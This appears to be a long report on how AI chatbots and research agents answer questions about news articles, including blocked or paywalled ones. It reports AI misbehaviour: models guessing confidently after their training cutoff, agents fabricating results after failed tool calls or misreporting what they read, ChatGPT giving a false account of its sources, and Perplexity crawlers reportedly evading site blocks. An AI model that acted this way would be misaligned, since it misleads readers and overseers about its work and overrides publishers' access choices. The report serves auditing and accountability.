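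If each wrong answer loses *c* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of one point, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With three points the threshold is 75%, and with nine it is 90%. (The 2025 paper pairs 75% with a penalty of two, which doesn't match its own formula.) The paper recommends that benchmarks state the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust how readily it guesses.

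*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, gives an example from SimpleQA, a factual quiz. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly every question and got more than three-quarters wrong, yet it scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. Changing the reward seems to help. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

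In this account, much of the blame falls on benchmarks that the whole industry shares. But three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which decides for itself how to train its models. The McGill results also show that companies facing the same benchmarks have produced models that guess at very different rates. The incentive probably explains why models tend to guess, but developers can do a lot to resist it.

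### 2,267 stories with web search turned off

For the no-search test, Bridgman and Owen collected 2,267 prominent Canadian news stories from January 2024 to February 2026 (1,511 in English and 756 in French). They used a language model to turn each headline into a question with a date, such as what happened when Canada announced a cap on international students in January 2024. They then put the questions to a cheap model and a flagship model from each of four companies and got 18,134 answers.

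With web search off, a detailed answer about a story published after the model's training cutoff had to be mostly guesswork. Cheap and flagship models each showed at least partial knowledge in 76% of their answers about stories from before the cutoff. For stories from after it, only 11% of the cheap models' answers and 7% of the flagships' were accurate.

| Model | Cheap version: later stories answered with substance | Share of those answers that were wrong | Wrong answers as a share of all later stories | Flagship version: later stories answered with substance |
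|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 72% | 69% | 50% | 24% |
| Grok | 68% | 88% | 60% | 41% |
| Claude | 7% | Not reported | At most 7% | Not reported |

The fourth column multiplies the second by the third. The researchers don't give error shares for the individual flagship models, but the ChatGPT and Grok flagships attempted far fewer answers than their cheap versions. Claude's cheap version declined to answer nearly every question about events it couldn't have had information about.

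Two of ChatGPT's errors show how the guesses worked. The cheap version, GPT-5 mini, had a knowledge cutoff of May 2024. Asked about the Bank of Canada's decision the following month, it answered that the Bank had held its interest rate, but the Bank had cut it. The rate had not changed since July 2023, so older coverage would have suggested another hold. Asked about Calgary's water crisis that June, the model described flash floods that overwhelmed the storm drains. The cause was a broken water main. Floods are a common kind of water crisis, and Calgary had a severe one in 2013, which may have influenced the answer.

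About 31% of ChatGPT's guesses were not labelled "wrong", because some questions gave away much of the story and some answers were too vague to be false. The companies also report their own cutoff dates, which may be approximate. The model that scored the answers had only the original headline and a list of outlets to check them against, and its accuracy ratings agreed only moderately with a second model's (0.49 out of 1). The error shares are therefore rough, but scoring problems can't plausibly explain the gap between 72% and 7%.

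The results also illustrate Kalai and colleagues' complaint that accuracy scores reward guessing. On stories that neither group could know, the cheap models scored 11% and the flagships 7%, so a leaderboard that counted only right answers would have ranked the cheap models first. The researchers attribute much of the cheap models' apparent accuracy to freer guessing, although the two groups had somewhat different cutoffs and so were tested on different stories.

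The researchers also tried five of the questions in the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Claude without web search. One was about an altered map that Donald Trump had posted in January 2026. Both companies' flagship models had declined that question through the API, but both consumer products answered it in detail. ChatGPT wrote about 350 words of plausible, unverified text. Claude's account was more accurate and included political context that would be hard to guess, so it may have had some newer information. One question can't establish a pattern, but it shows that a model that declines a question through the API may still answer it in the app.

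### Chatbots that could have searched

A consumer chatbot can answer without searching, like the models in the no-search test, because its software decides for each question whether to search. The Tow Center says this is why ChatGPT denied in January 2026 that US forces had captured Nicolás Maduro.

Perplexity also denied the capture and said any "sensational claims" the user had seen probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. A company spokesperson told *Wired* that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so used less computing power to answer it. *Wired* called such replies expected behaviour for models with old training data. The Columbia Journalism Review disagreed, arguing that if a company advertises live search, failing to use it for a plain question about current events is a product defect. That seems right for ChatGPT, which got the answer once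 it searched. Users can't see how the software decides whether to search, so they can hardly be expected to allow for its mistakes.

The episode shows auditors that a denial can also be a guess. A reply that no such article exists may come from a tool that hasn't searched for it, so it shouldn't count as declining to answer.

### Checks that expose a guess

An auditor can test for guesswork in four ways, each of which leaves something open.

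| Check | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Open every link and read the page | An invented address, or a real page that lacks the claimed facts | A guess with a genuine link from the search results attached |
| Repeat the question in new conversations | Details that the model makes up afresh each time | A stock guess that comes out the same every time |
| Use articles newer than the training cutoff | Memory of the article | Memory of earlier coverage of the same subject |
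| Include invented headlines | Any source for a description of the article, since no article exists | Whether the answer about a particular real article was a guess |

Checking links by hand is slow, but automatic checks can mislead. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the links that ten AI products had cited and found that 5% to 18% didn't work, depending on the product. The researchers classed a dead link as invented if the Internet Archive had no saved copy of the page, which gave rates of 3% to 13%.

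That method needs care with news. The researchers describe their rates as conservative, but a real page looks invented if it is missing from the Archive, and many news publishers now block the Archive. Their software also set aside pages that returned code 403, meaning the server refused the request, because nearly all of them turned out to exist. Anyone auditing blocked articles will get many such refusals and shouldn't count them as dead links.

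Repeating a question exposes guesswork well when a model has no basis for any particular answer, as with Kalai's three birthdays, but less well when the headline suggests an obvious story. If the Bank of Canada seems likely to hold its rate, a model may give that answer every time. With search on, answers can also vary because the search results changed, so the auditor should save the cited pages from each run.

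Invented headlines give the auditor a baseline. They should resemble the publisher's real ones, and the auditor should search first to confirm that no similar article exists. The auditor should also avoid accusing real people in these headlines, since the tool may elaborate on the accusation.

Suppose a tool describes 40% of the invented articles and 70% of the real blocked ones. If it guesses equally often whenever it lacks a source, and *s* is the share of real articles for which it found one, then:

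0.70 = *s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.40

This gives *s* = 0.5. The tool had a source for half of the real articles and described another 20% by guessing, so about two in seven of its descriptions were guesswork. The estimate depends on the tool guessing equally often about invented headlines and real ones it has no source for. Some tools may also accept an invented headline out of deference to the user, much as GPT-5 accepted most of the false details in the BBC-based test.

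### Research agents and pages that did not load

Research agents search repeatedly, open pages and write long reports with citations, but they may cite pages they haven't opened. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) checked the logs behind 65 reports from each of two models with web search. OpenAI's GPT Luna 5.6 had opened 95 of the 496 documents it cited, or 19%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had opened 34 of 1,458, or 2%. For about two-thirds of its reports, each model cited sources without opening a single page.

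The models may not have invented what they wrote about the other documents, because search results can include some of a page's text. Luna worked mostly from extracts with a median length of 585 characters, about the length of a short paragraph. That is enough to learn an article's main finding but usually not its qualifications. The researchers then gave the models the full documents and told them to match their claims to the evidence. Together, these changes cut the share of materially overstated claims from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet, and neither worked nearly as well alone.

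An agent can open a page without getting the article. A web server answers each request with a status code, and 200 means success. For *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, Zhang (2026) requested 7,293 pages in October 2026 with a simple program that doesn't run a page's code. About 60% returned code 200, but 20.9% of those lacked the page's main content and contained something else, such as an empty page frame, a bot test, a block notice or a consent request. A closer review of a sample suggested that the automatic labels somewhat overstated the problem. The labels may also have missed paywalls, which matter for news, because Zhang had no category for them. A page with two free paragraphs and a subscription notice could have counted as content.

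Zhang also requested made-up addresses, and 13.1% of the sites that replied returned status code 200 for a page that didn't exist. An auditor who opens links therefore has to look at the page as well as the status code.

An agent's response to such a failure depends heavily on whether it receives any sign of the failure. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) used 1,024 questions about fictional records, such as bank balances and stock levels, and made every lookup fail. The main analysis covers 688 of them. With a typical set of instructions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a false value or a false reason for declining in 14.1% of cases. The rate was zero when the lookup returned an error message, and 45.3% when it reported success but replaced the value with "[REDACTED]".

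*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes 2,100 test runs with deliberate faults, in which four agents gave a confident wrong answer 6% to 26% of the time. They reported the failure 78% of the time when the system denied them permission and 53% of the time when it asked for a login. They invented more when a tool returned only part of the data. One agent added up the half of a table it had received and presented the sum as the total. For news, this suggests that an AI is less likely to make up an answer when a site openly refuses its request than when a page loads without the article.

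The two studies seem to disagree about partial results, since only 3.5% of answers were false in Sethi and colleagues' test when the data was cut off before the requested value. This may be because an agent that needs one number can see that it's missing, while an agent asked for a total can still calculate one from incomplete data. Summarising an article from its first two paragraphs is more like calculating that total.

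Search also makes failure hard to notice. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) points out that a search tool can't detect its own failure. If nothing on the web describes the blocked article, the agent may receive pages about something similar.

An agent's final report can misstate what the agent read. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a case in which DeepSeek's V4 Pro reported that it had analysed two historical texts in full, although its log shows that the downloads had been cut short. An AI grader gave the report full marks because it never compared the report with the log.

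None of these studies focuses on news publishers, and the journalism audits have mostly tested chatbots. CJR's trial of the Atlas and Comet browsers came closest, but it described only three articles. A proper test would give research agents questions that lead to articles with a known access status, save the text that each request returned, and compare that text with the agent's account of what the article found.

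### What an honest answer discloses

A bare "not found" can hide several different problems. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a research assistant for academic groups, with a reading tool that reports these problems separately. The table adapts this idea to news articles.

| What happened | What the answer should tell the reader |
|---|---|
| The tool read the whole article, which lacks the requested fact | The article doesn't contain it |
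| The tool received only the opening paragraphs | The summary covers only those paragraphs |
| The publisher's site refused the tool | The tool couldn't open the article, and any findings come from other named sources |
| Several articles fit the description | Which ones they are, so that the reader can choose |
| The search found no trace of the article | The search found nothing, though the article may still exist |

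For the *Toronto Star*'s condominium article, an honest answer would also warn that the article may contain more than *Toronto Life* reported.

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) offers three useful labels for scoring answers: no answer because of a failure, an answer from another source with the failure disclosed, and a confident answer that doesn't mention a failure. *AgentAbstain* (2026) similarly treats an agent that works around a failed tool as disclosing the failure if it marks the parts that can't be verified, but not if it presents the result as complete.

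The stated reason also has to be true. Sethi and colleagues count it as dishonest if a model attributes a failed lookup to a policy or a missing ability. The access record helps check this too, since chatbots can misdescribe their own sources.

Developers can make disclosure more likely by telling a tool to state whether retrieval succeeded. When Sethi and colleagues told Gemini to begin each answer with a line marking the retrieval as "OK" or "FAILED", the share of dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. An auditor could use the same instruction to test whether inviting a tool to admit failure changes its answers about blocked articles.

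### The cost of declining too often

A tool that declined every question would never guess, but it would be useless. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the 2025 paper, argues that false answers aren't inevitable because models can decline when they are uncertain. But a model's uncertainty is an imperfect guide to whether it is wrong.

The cheap version of Claude showed knowledge in only 32% of its answers about stories from before its training cutoff, compared with 89% to 94% for the other three cheap models. Bridgman and Owen attribute this to a habit of refusing when uncertain, not to a lack of training data. Users lost less than those figures suggest, because some of what Claude withheld would have been wrong. On average, only 37% of the cheap models' knowledgeable answers were fully accurate.

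Other methods involve a similar trade-off. Kalai and colleagues (2026) had four leading models answer each of 4,326 questions twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. Every model made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), instructions to decline when they lacked evidence led two older OpenAI models to refuse 10% of the questions they could have answered.

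An audit of blocked articles should also include some open ones. A tool that responds that it can't open a freely available article is also making a mistake, and its high rate of declining to answer about blocked articles deserves less credit.

### Why readers seldom catch a guess

Readers could catch many guesses by following the links, but they rarely do. Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mishra and colleagues interviewed 53 regular chatbot users in the United States and India for *Action, Ease & Personalization* (2026). The interviewees tended to take links as an assurance of accuracy and rarely felt a need to open them. They checked an answer mainly when it contradicted what they believed or when the stakes were high. A stock guess describes what usually happens, so it is unlikely to contradict a reader's beliefs and prompt a check.

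A guess is even more convincing when it cites a familiar outlet. CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) reports on a study in which Nick Hagar, a researcher at Northwestern University, and colleagues interviewed twenty people. Some participants scanned the citations for names such as CNN or the *New York Times*, often without clicking. Hagar summarised their reasoning as being that they trusted CNN, so they could trust what the AI told them. If the tool never opened the CNN article, they are trusting an answer that isn't based on it.

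Hagar's participants put up with mistakes because the answers were quick and convenient, and none of the 53 people in the other study had stopped using chatbots because of mistakes. The samples are too small to show how common these attitudes are. Readers get little help from an answer's tone, since ChatGPT seldom expressed doubt in the quotation tests.

Some interviewees checked answers by asking a second chatbot the same question. That can expose a random invention, but two models working from the same headline may well make the same guess.

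## Testing whether the tool read the restricted page

When an answer about a blocked article is accurate and clearly not a guess, the tool may have opened the page despite the publisher's refusal, or it may have used a copy, a search result or its training data. The answer can look the same in each case, so an auditor usually needs evidence from outside the answer to tell whether the tool opened the page.

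### Five kinds of evidence

The table runs from the strongest evidence to the weakest.

| Evidence | What it supports | Innocent explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An entry in the publisher's server log | A program using the tool's name requested the page | Another program borrowed the name, or the server sent back a refusal instead of the article |
| Text from a decoy site that nobody else has seen | The page's text reached the tool | Another company's crawler found the page and passed on the text |
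| A fact published nowhere else | The tool had some of the article's contents | The auditor missed a copy or a post, or the model learned the fact in training |
| A correct address that nobody could predict | The tool had a record of the page | A search index supplied the address |
| A correct identification alone | The tool connected the question with the article | A headline, a snippet or secondary coverage was enough |

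A website's server log records the requests the site receives, typically with the time, the page, the visitor's network address and the name the visitor's software supplied. Any program can use the name ChatGPT-User, so the publisher should compare the visitor's address with those OpenAI publishes. The publisher should also check what the server sent back, because a visitor stopped by a server-side paywall may have received only the headline and opening paragraphs.

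If a publisher's server log shows no visit when someone asked the question, the tool may still have read the page earlier and answered from a stored copy. TollBit, which monitors AI bots for publishers, tested this for its *State of the Bots* (2025) by setting up an open web page with a code that changed every second. It asked chatbots for the latest code hundreds of times and compared their answers with the server's log. ChatGPT kept returning the same code for about 30 minutes and Gemini for about 15. Claude was still returning its first code when the test ended after 16 days. All three cited the page even when they had used a stored copy and the log showed no new visit.

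A decoy is a new website that the auditor builds and tells nobody about. If a tool can describe the site's text, it can't have relied on syndicated copies, other people's comments or old training data. But the tool's company may not have fetched the page itself, since AI companies also get text from other firms. An auditor who controls the decoy's server can check its log for the visitor. An accurate description and a matching log entry are much stronger evidence together than either is alone.

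A fact that seems to appear only in the restricted article is weaker evidence that the tool read the page, because a subscriber may have posted it somewhere the auditor didn't look. Choosing an article newer than the model's training cutoff rules out the training data as the source, but it doesn't rule out a post like that. A correct URL is even weaker evidence, because the tool may have taken it from a list of search results. The paywalled URLs in the McGill audit's answers may have come from such a list.

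Perplexity correctly identified all the *National Geographic* excerpts, but that doesn't by itself show that it read the restricted pages. Perplexity says on an undated help page that when a site blocks its crawler, "we may still index the domain, headline, and a brief factual summary". That might be enough to identify an article, although the company doesn't explain how it gets a summary of a page that its crawler isn't allowed to read.

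### Press Gazette and the Telegraph's profits

In a case from November 2025, ChatGPT's answer combined facts exclusive to one publication with links to unpredictable web addresses. *ChatGPT took Press Gazette content then said that could not have happened* (Ponsford, 2025) describes how Press Gazette, a British publication about the news industry, asked ChatGPT to chart the *Telegraph*'s profits using Press Gazette's information. ChatGPT gave operating profits for thirteen of the years from 2005 to 2023 and linked to Press Gazette articles. Press Gazette keeps its entire archive behind a paywall, though registered readers can open two articles a month for free.

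Press Gazette then asked ChatGPT how it could extract data from a paywalled site without permission. ChatGPT replied that it had no login and that its output came "entirely from internal reasoning, not external retrieval". It also said that dozens of other sources repeated the figures, and that it had made up the links, which looked plausible because the site's addresses followed a predictable pattern.

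Ponsford writes that the addresses are complicated and hard to predict, yet all of them were correct. ChatGPT can't plausibly have invented them. It probably took them from a search index, or conceivably memorised them in training.

The figures are better evidence that ChatGPT had the articles' contents, since many of them had appeared only in Press Gazette. But headlines and snippets often include profit figures, and archive articles are old enough to have been in the training data. Some publishers let Google's crawler through their paywalls so that their articles appear in search results, and Paul Lomax of NLA Media Access, the newspaper licensing agency, said ChatGPT could get through such paywalls too. Press Gazette's server log might have shown whether that happened, but Ponsford doesn't report checking it.

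Finally, Press Gazette asked ChatGPT to redo the chart without paywalled sources. This took much longer and produced figures for only ten of the thirteen years, and some differed from the original ones. The new figures came from *Guardian* reports and the Telegraph Media Group's public statements. If dozens of free sources had repeated the original figures, as ChatGPT claimed, it should have found more of them.

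Auditors can make the same second request and compare the answers with and without the restricted outlet to roughly estimate what the outlet contributed. In this case, it contributed figures for at least three years that ChatGPT didn't find elsewhere, and possibly more, because some of the other ten figures didn't match. The estimate is rough because a better search might have found free sources for the missing years.

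The combined evidence makes it very likely that ChatGPT used Press Gazette's material in some form, but it doesn't establish that ChatGPT opened the paywalled pages that day.

### Why a model's account of its sources is not evidence

ChatGPT's denial shouldn't count as evidence for or against its having visited the page. When a user asks a model how it produced an earlier answer, the model writes a new answer based on the conversation so far. Unless the software has kept a record of the searches in that conversation, the model has no information about what it searched, so it produces an explanation that fits the question. Press Gazette's question implied that ChatGPT had done something wrong, so a denial was a plausible reply.

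The journalist Leo Kelion, an editor at the investment manager Baillie Gifford, responded to the case by telling readers that a model can't explain its reasoning from an earlier run because it reloads the conversation and starts again. Chris Moran, the *Guardian*'s head of editorial innovation and AI, made much the same point, calling such an explanation "a kind of ersatz apology".

Some of what ChatGPT wrote may have been true. It probably had no Press Gazette login, but it didn't need one if the text came from a search index or a stored copy. However, a reader could check its statement about the links and find that it was false.

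Output stating that the tool read an article is no more reliable than a denial. Research agents have misreported their own downloads, and a model may have received only two paragraphs of an article when its answer states that it read the whole thing. The auditor should look for records that the software made while the tool was working, such as a list of the pages it requested. Those records can show whether the tool retrieved the page, regardless of what the answer states.

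### Cloudflare's decoy sites

The best-known decoy test comes from Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects web pages for more than a fifth of web domains. *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (Corral, Singhal and colleagues, August 2025) reported complaints from Cloudflare's customers. The customers said they had disallowed Perplexity's crawlers in robots.txt and blocked them at the server, but Perplexity could still describe their pages. Cloudflare confirmed that the blocks were stopping the crawlers Perplexity had publicly named.

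Cloudflare's engineers bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed and nobody could easily discover. Each site's robots.txt refused all automated visitors, and a server rule blocked both of Perplexity's named bots. When the engineers asked Perplexity about the domains, it gave detailed information about their contents. According to Corral and colleagues, software presenting itself as an ordinary browser had visited the pages. They attributed 3 to 6 million such requests a day across the web to Perplexity, in addition to 20 to 25 million under its declared name.

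Two comparisons support Cloudflare's interpretation. When Cloudflare successfully blocked the undeclared visitor, Perplexity turned to other websites and its answers became vaguer, which suggests that the earlier detail had come from the blocked pages. Cloudflare also ran the test on ChatGPT. ChatGPT-User read the robots.txt file and stopped. When the engineers replaced the robots.txt refusal with a block page, ChatGPT-User stopped again, and no other visitor followed.

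Perplexity disputed the findings. CyberScoop's *AI company Perplexity is sneaking to get around blocks on crawlers* quotes its spokesperson Jesse Dwyer, who called Cloudflare's post a "sales pitch", said its screenshots "show that no content was accessed", and said the bot "isn't even ours". TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools* quotes a later statement in which Perplexity said Cloudflare had mistaken unrelated traffic from BrowserBase, which runs web browsers remotely for other companies, for Perplexity's own. Perplexity said it used BrowserBase only occasionally, for fewer than 45,000 requests a day.

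If that number is right, Perplexity was responsible for at most 1.5% of the undeclared traffic that Cloudflare attributed to it. This would be a serious error in Cloudflare's estimate, but it wouldn't explain the results from the decoy sites. Perplexity's answers described pages that nobody else knew about, so if BrowserBase fetched them, it presumably did so for Perplexity. The claim that no content was accessed, however, contradicts the decoy result. Outsiders can't easily settle that disagreement because Cloudflare published screenshots without stating how many domains it used or how many questions it asked.

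Because the domains were secret, the engineers had to name them in their questions. The test therefore shows only what Perplexity did when a user pointed it to a restricted site, not whether it would have gathered the pages in advance.

Perplexity also writes on its help page that it uses third-party crawlers to help build its search index and has updated its agreements so that these crawlers respect robots.txt, particularly on news sites. It says it has switched off a feature that let users request summaries of blocked URLs. An auditor can't tell from these statements what a particular answer drew on, and because the page is undated, can't confidently match them to any one test.

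ChatGPT's good result is also out of date. Four months later, OpenAI removed its commitment that ChatGPT-User would follow robots.txt, and publishers' logs have since recorded many visits by ChatGPT-User to pages that disallow it.

### How often bots disregard robots.txt

TollBit has published the longest series of figures on this, based on traffic to its customers' websites. Its measure has changed from report to report, so the table includes the denominators.

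| Period | Share disregarding robots.txt | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | 3.3% | Requests from all AI bots |
| April to June 2025 | 13.26% | Requests from all AI bots |
| October to December 2025 | 30% | All AI bot scrapes |
| October to December 2025 | 42% | Scrapes by ChatGPT-User |
| January to June 2026 | About 15% | Identified AI page fetchers on European sites |

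The 2024 and early 2025 figures come from TollBit, and Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* reports the late 2025 figures. The 2026 figure appears in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot*. It covers only page fetchers and European sites, so it doesn't mean that violations halved.

The rise from 3.3% to 30% is also hard to interpret, because the rate can go up when publishers disallow bots on more pages, even if the bots behave as before. For example, a bot that ignores robots.txt and sends 100 of its 1,000 requests to disallowed pages has a rate of 10%. If publishers then disallow more pages, so that 400 of its next 1,000 requests go to disallowed pages, its rate rises to 40%. TollBit's customers did disallow bots more often over this period, which probably accounts for some of the increase.

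PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026) points out that a bot can't violate a rule that nobody has written, which is a problem when judging newer bots. Only 9% of the European sites refused Anthropic's Claude-User, so a low count of violations would be weak evidence of good behaviour. A better measure would be the share of refused pages a bot opened, out of those it had reason to open. Server logs can't provide this, because a bot that obeys robots.txt never requests the refused pages.

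TollBit counts any request for an address disallowed in robots.txt as a bypass, whatever the bot's operator has promised. Its figures combine visits that break an operator's promise with visits that the operator openly says the file doesn't govern. OpenAI changed its policy on December 9, 2025, during the quarter covered by the 42% figure, so that figure includes visits from before and after the change.

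In the first half of 2026, ChatGPT-User reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named it in their robots.txt files. One visit may be enough for a site to be counted, so a heavily used fetcher has more chances to add sites to the count than a rarely used one.

Both TollBit and Cloudflare profit from concern about bots. TollBit sells publishers a paywall that charges AI bots for access, and Cloudflare sells tools that detect and block them. This is a reason to look for other data, though it doesn't make their measurements wrong. Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds* puts TollBit's 2026 sample at 3,906 publishers, 456 of them European. TollBit found much heavier scraping in Europe than in North America, but Cloudflare's data showed more bot requests in North America, and the security company DataDome found no consistent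 gap. The results evidently depend on which customers each company has.

The counts may also be too low. TollBit counts identified bots, so it would miss AI browsers such as Comet, which pass for human visitors.

Publishers can examine their own traffic instead of relying on these averages. *AI bots ignored our “do not enter” sign* (Nakashima, 2026), published in November 2026 by the San Francisco Bay Area site Local News Matters, describes how bots disregarded the site's refusal and how the site blocked them. Such accounts don't depend on a security company's choice of customers, though a local newsroom's experience may differ from a national newspaper's. To audit a single answer, a publisher would also need to match a log entry to the article and the time of the question.

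### Whether the refusal covers a page that a user requested

A log entry can show that ChatGPT-User opened a page that the site's robots.txt disallowed, but AI companies disagree about whether that breaks a rule. OpenAI says ChatGPT-User is exempt because its visits "are initiated by a user". Perplexity claims the same exemption for its own fetcher, while Anthropic says all three of its bots follow robots.txt, as Search Engine Journal reports. Google also exempts its user-triggered fetchers, and added one called Google-Agent to the list in March 2026.

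Perplexity made the fullest case for the exemption in its reply to Cloudflare, arguing that a crawler visits millions of pages in advance, whereas an assistant opens a few because someone has just asked a question. In Fast Company Middle East's summary, a site willing to show a page to a person should also show it to a bot acting for that person. Montti, in *Perplexity Says Cloudflare Is Blocking Legitimate AI Assistants*, notes that Perplexity compared its fetching with Google's, although Google's user-triggered visits then served purposes such as reading text aloud. The comparison is closer now that Google has Google-Agent.

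Publishers reply that a site that refuses ChatGPT-User by name almost certainly wants to keep it out. Lomax called OpenAI's argument "tenuous". A person who opens the page may see its advertisements or subscribe, but when a fetcher retrieves the text, the person stays in the chatbot. Cloudflare similarly argues that an advertisement signals that the owner wanted a person to see the page. Since September 15, 2026, it has blocked training crawlers and user-triggered agents by default on pages with advertisements, for domains new to its service.

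The robots.txt standard doesn't settle whether a fetcher counts as a crawler. Techdirt's *Crawlers And Agents And Bots, Oh My* (2024) explains that the standard defines crawlers only as "automatic clients", and that most of its context concerns bulk visits to pages. A fetcher is automatic in the sense that software makes the request, but it may open only one page.

The comparison with a browser is reasonable for a tool that opens a free page for one user and then discards it. It was less accurate for ChatGPT in TollBit's test, where ChatGPT used a page fetched for one account to answer another for up to half an hour. The comparison also doesn't justify reading past a paywall. A browser shows a non-subscriber the subscription notice, so a tool acting for that person should get no further. The comparison could justify opening a free AP News article that is closed to bots, but not a paywalled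 article in Press Gazette's archive.

A US appeals court considered a related question in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Amazon objected to the AI assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, which shops on Amazon's site through customers' accounts. In March 2026 a district judge granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against unauthorised computer access, and a similar California law. The injunction never took effect because the courts suspended it during the appeal.

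The Ninth Circuit overturned the preliminary injunction against Perplexity on August 4, 2026. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that, in the court's view, the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The judges described the assistant as "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes", according to Ballard Spahr (2026). This is close to the AI companies' argument about fetchers, but the court ruled only on whether Amazon was likely to win, and the case has gone back to the lower court.

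The reasoning also depended partly on how Comet works. The assistant takes screenshots in the user's browser and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity, which returns instructions. Comet did something similar when it returned the *MIT Technology Review* article in CJR's test. ChatGPT-User sends its requests from OpenAI's network, so a court could decide that OpenAI, not the user, is gaining access.

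An earlier decision, *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, may matter more for free articles. In that case, the Ninth Circuit held that scraping publicly available data isn't access "without authorization" under the same federal law (Ropes & Gray, *Tool or Intruder*, 2026). A subscriber-only article is more like Amazon's password-protected accounts. Neither decision makes a robots.txt refusal binding on a fetcher or settles whether copying or summarising an article infringes copyright.

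## Measuring what blocking changes

Publishers block AI tools to stop them from using articles for free or to pressure AI companies into paying. Researchers usually test whether blocking works by comparing how often AI answers cite publishers that block and publishers that don't. The results are hard to interpret because publishers choose whether to block, and those that do tend to be large and well known.

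### Comparing publishers fairly

A citation study needs a baseline, such as the news links that an ordinary search returns for the same questions. Suppose publishers that block an AI tool still get 70% of the news links in its answers. If they get 90% in the ordinary search, they have lost ground in the AI tool, and other publishers' share has tripled from 10% to 30%. Without the baseline, the 70% figure could be mistaken for evidence that blocking had failed.

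Following publishers that change their rules is better still. If a newspaper appears in 30% of a tool's answers before it blocks and 15% afterwards, the block may have caused only part of the drop. If similar newspapers that didn't block fell from 30% to 25% over the same weeks, the estimated effect is a loss of ten percentage points rather than fifteen. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the block.

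Citations also reflect only part of what a tool does with an article. In October 2026, SPUR, a coalition of publishers, released a technical standard that would have AI companies report each stage of an article's use separately. The stages include retrieving the content, loading it into the model's context, citing it and displaying it to the user, according to Press Gazette's *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*.

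Outside researchers mostly see the links that AI tools cite. The research-agent and broadcaster studies showed that a tool can link to a page it never opened, or give an answer that doesn't match the page. Even if a newspaper is cited less often, its reporting may still appear in the answers, because the tool may have taken it from another outlet.

### The BBC and the Guardian in four AI tools

In *Revealed* (2026), the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, compared the same publishers across ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to generate 100 news queries on subjects from politics to sport, ran them in October and November 2025, and analysed more than 2,500 links. Google produced an overview for only 61 of the queries.

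The table combines IPPR's shares of answers with the shares of news links from Tobitt (2026), *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*.

| Tool | Answers citing the BBC | News links going to the BBC | Answers citing the *Guardian* | News links going to the *Guardian* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0% | 0% | 58% | 27% |
| Gemini | 0% | 0% | 53% | 37% |
| AI Overviews | 52.5% | 41% | Not reported | Not reported |
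| Perplexity | 36% | 31% | Not reported | Not reported |

The share of answers citing an outlet and the outlet's share of news links can rank tools differently. The *Guardian* appeared in more of ChatGPT's answers than Gemini's but received a smaller share of ChatGPT's news links. This could happen if ChatGPT linked to more outlets per answer. If an answer has one link each to the *Guardian* and four other newspapers, it counts as one answer citing the *Guardian*, but the *Guardian* gets only a fifth of its news links. The share of answers better indicates how often readers come across an outlet, while the share of links better indicates how much competition the outlet has in those answers.

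Auditors should check which measure a source uses before comparing figures. According to the Polish article *Google pokazuje w Search Console kliknięcia z odpowiedzi AI w wyszukiwarce* (2026), Google's reports to site owners count two links to the same site in one AI answer as a single appearance, so they should be compared with IPPR's shares of answers, not its shares of links.

The BBC's results are good evidence that blocking can work. The BBC refuses AI crawlers, and in 2025 that refusal could apply to Gemini but not to AI Overviews. Both products come from Google, yet the BBC appeared in none of the 100 Gemini answers and in 32 of the 61 AI Overviews. Even allowing for the small sample, zero in 100 implies an underlying rate of no more than about 3%, so chance can't explain the gap.

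The BBC's absence from ChatGPT also looks deliberate. City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources* reports that OpenAI said it respects the choice of publishers "like BBC News" not to have their content in ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI may have been following robots.txt or acting on the BBC's known wishes, and the study can't show which. Perplexity cited the BBC in 36 answers despite the block, but the links don't show whether it had opened the pages.

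Some of the smaller figures matter less than their publicity suggested. For example, GB News, a right-leaning television channel, appeared in only three answers, but IPPR's headline was that ChatGPT draws on it more than on the BBC.

### Whether the Guardian's licence explains its lead

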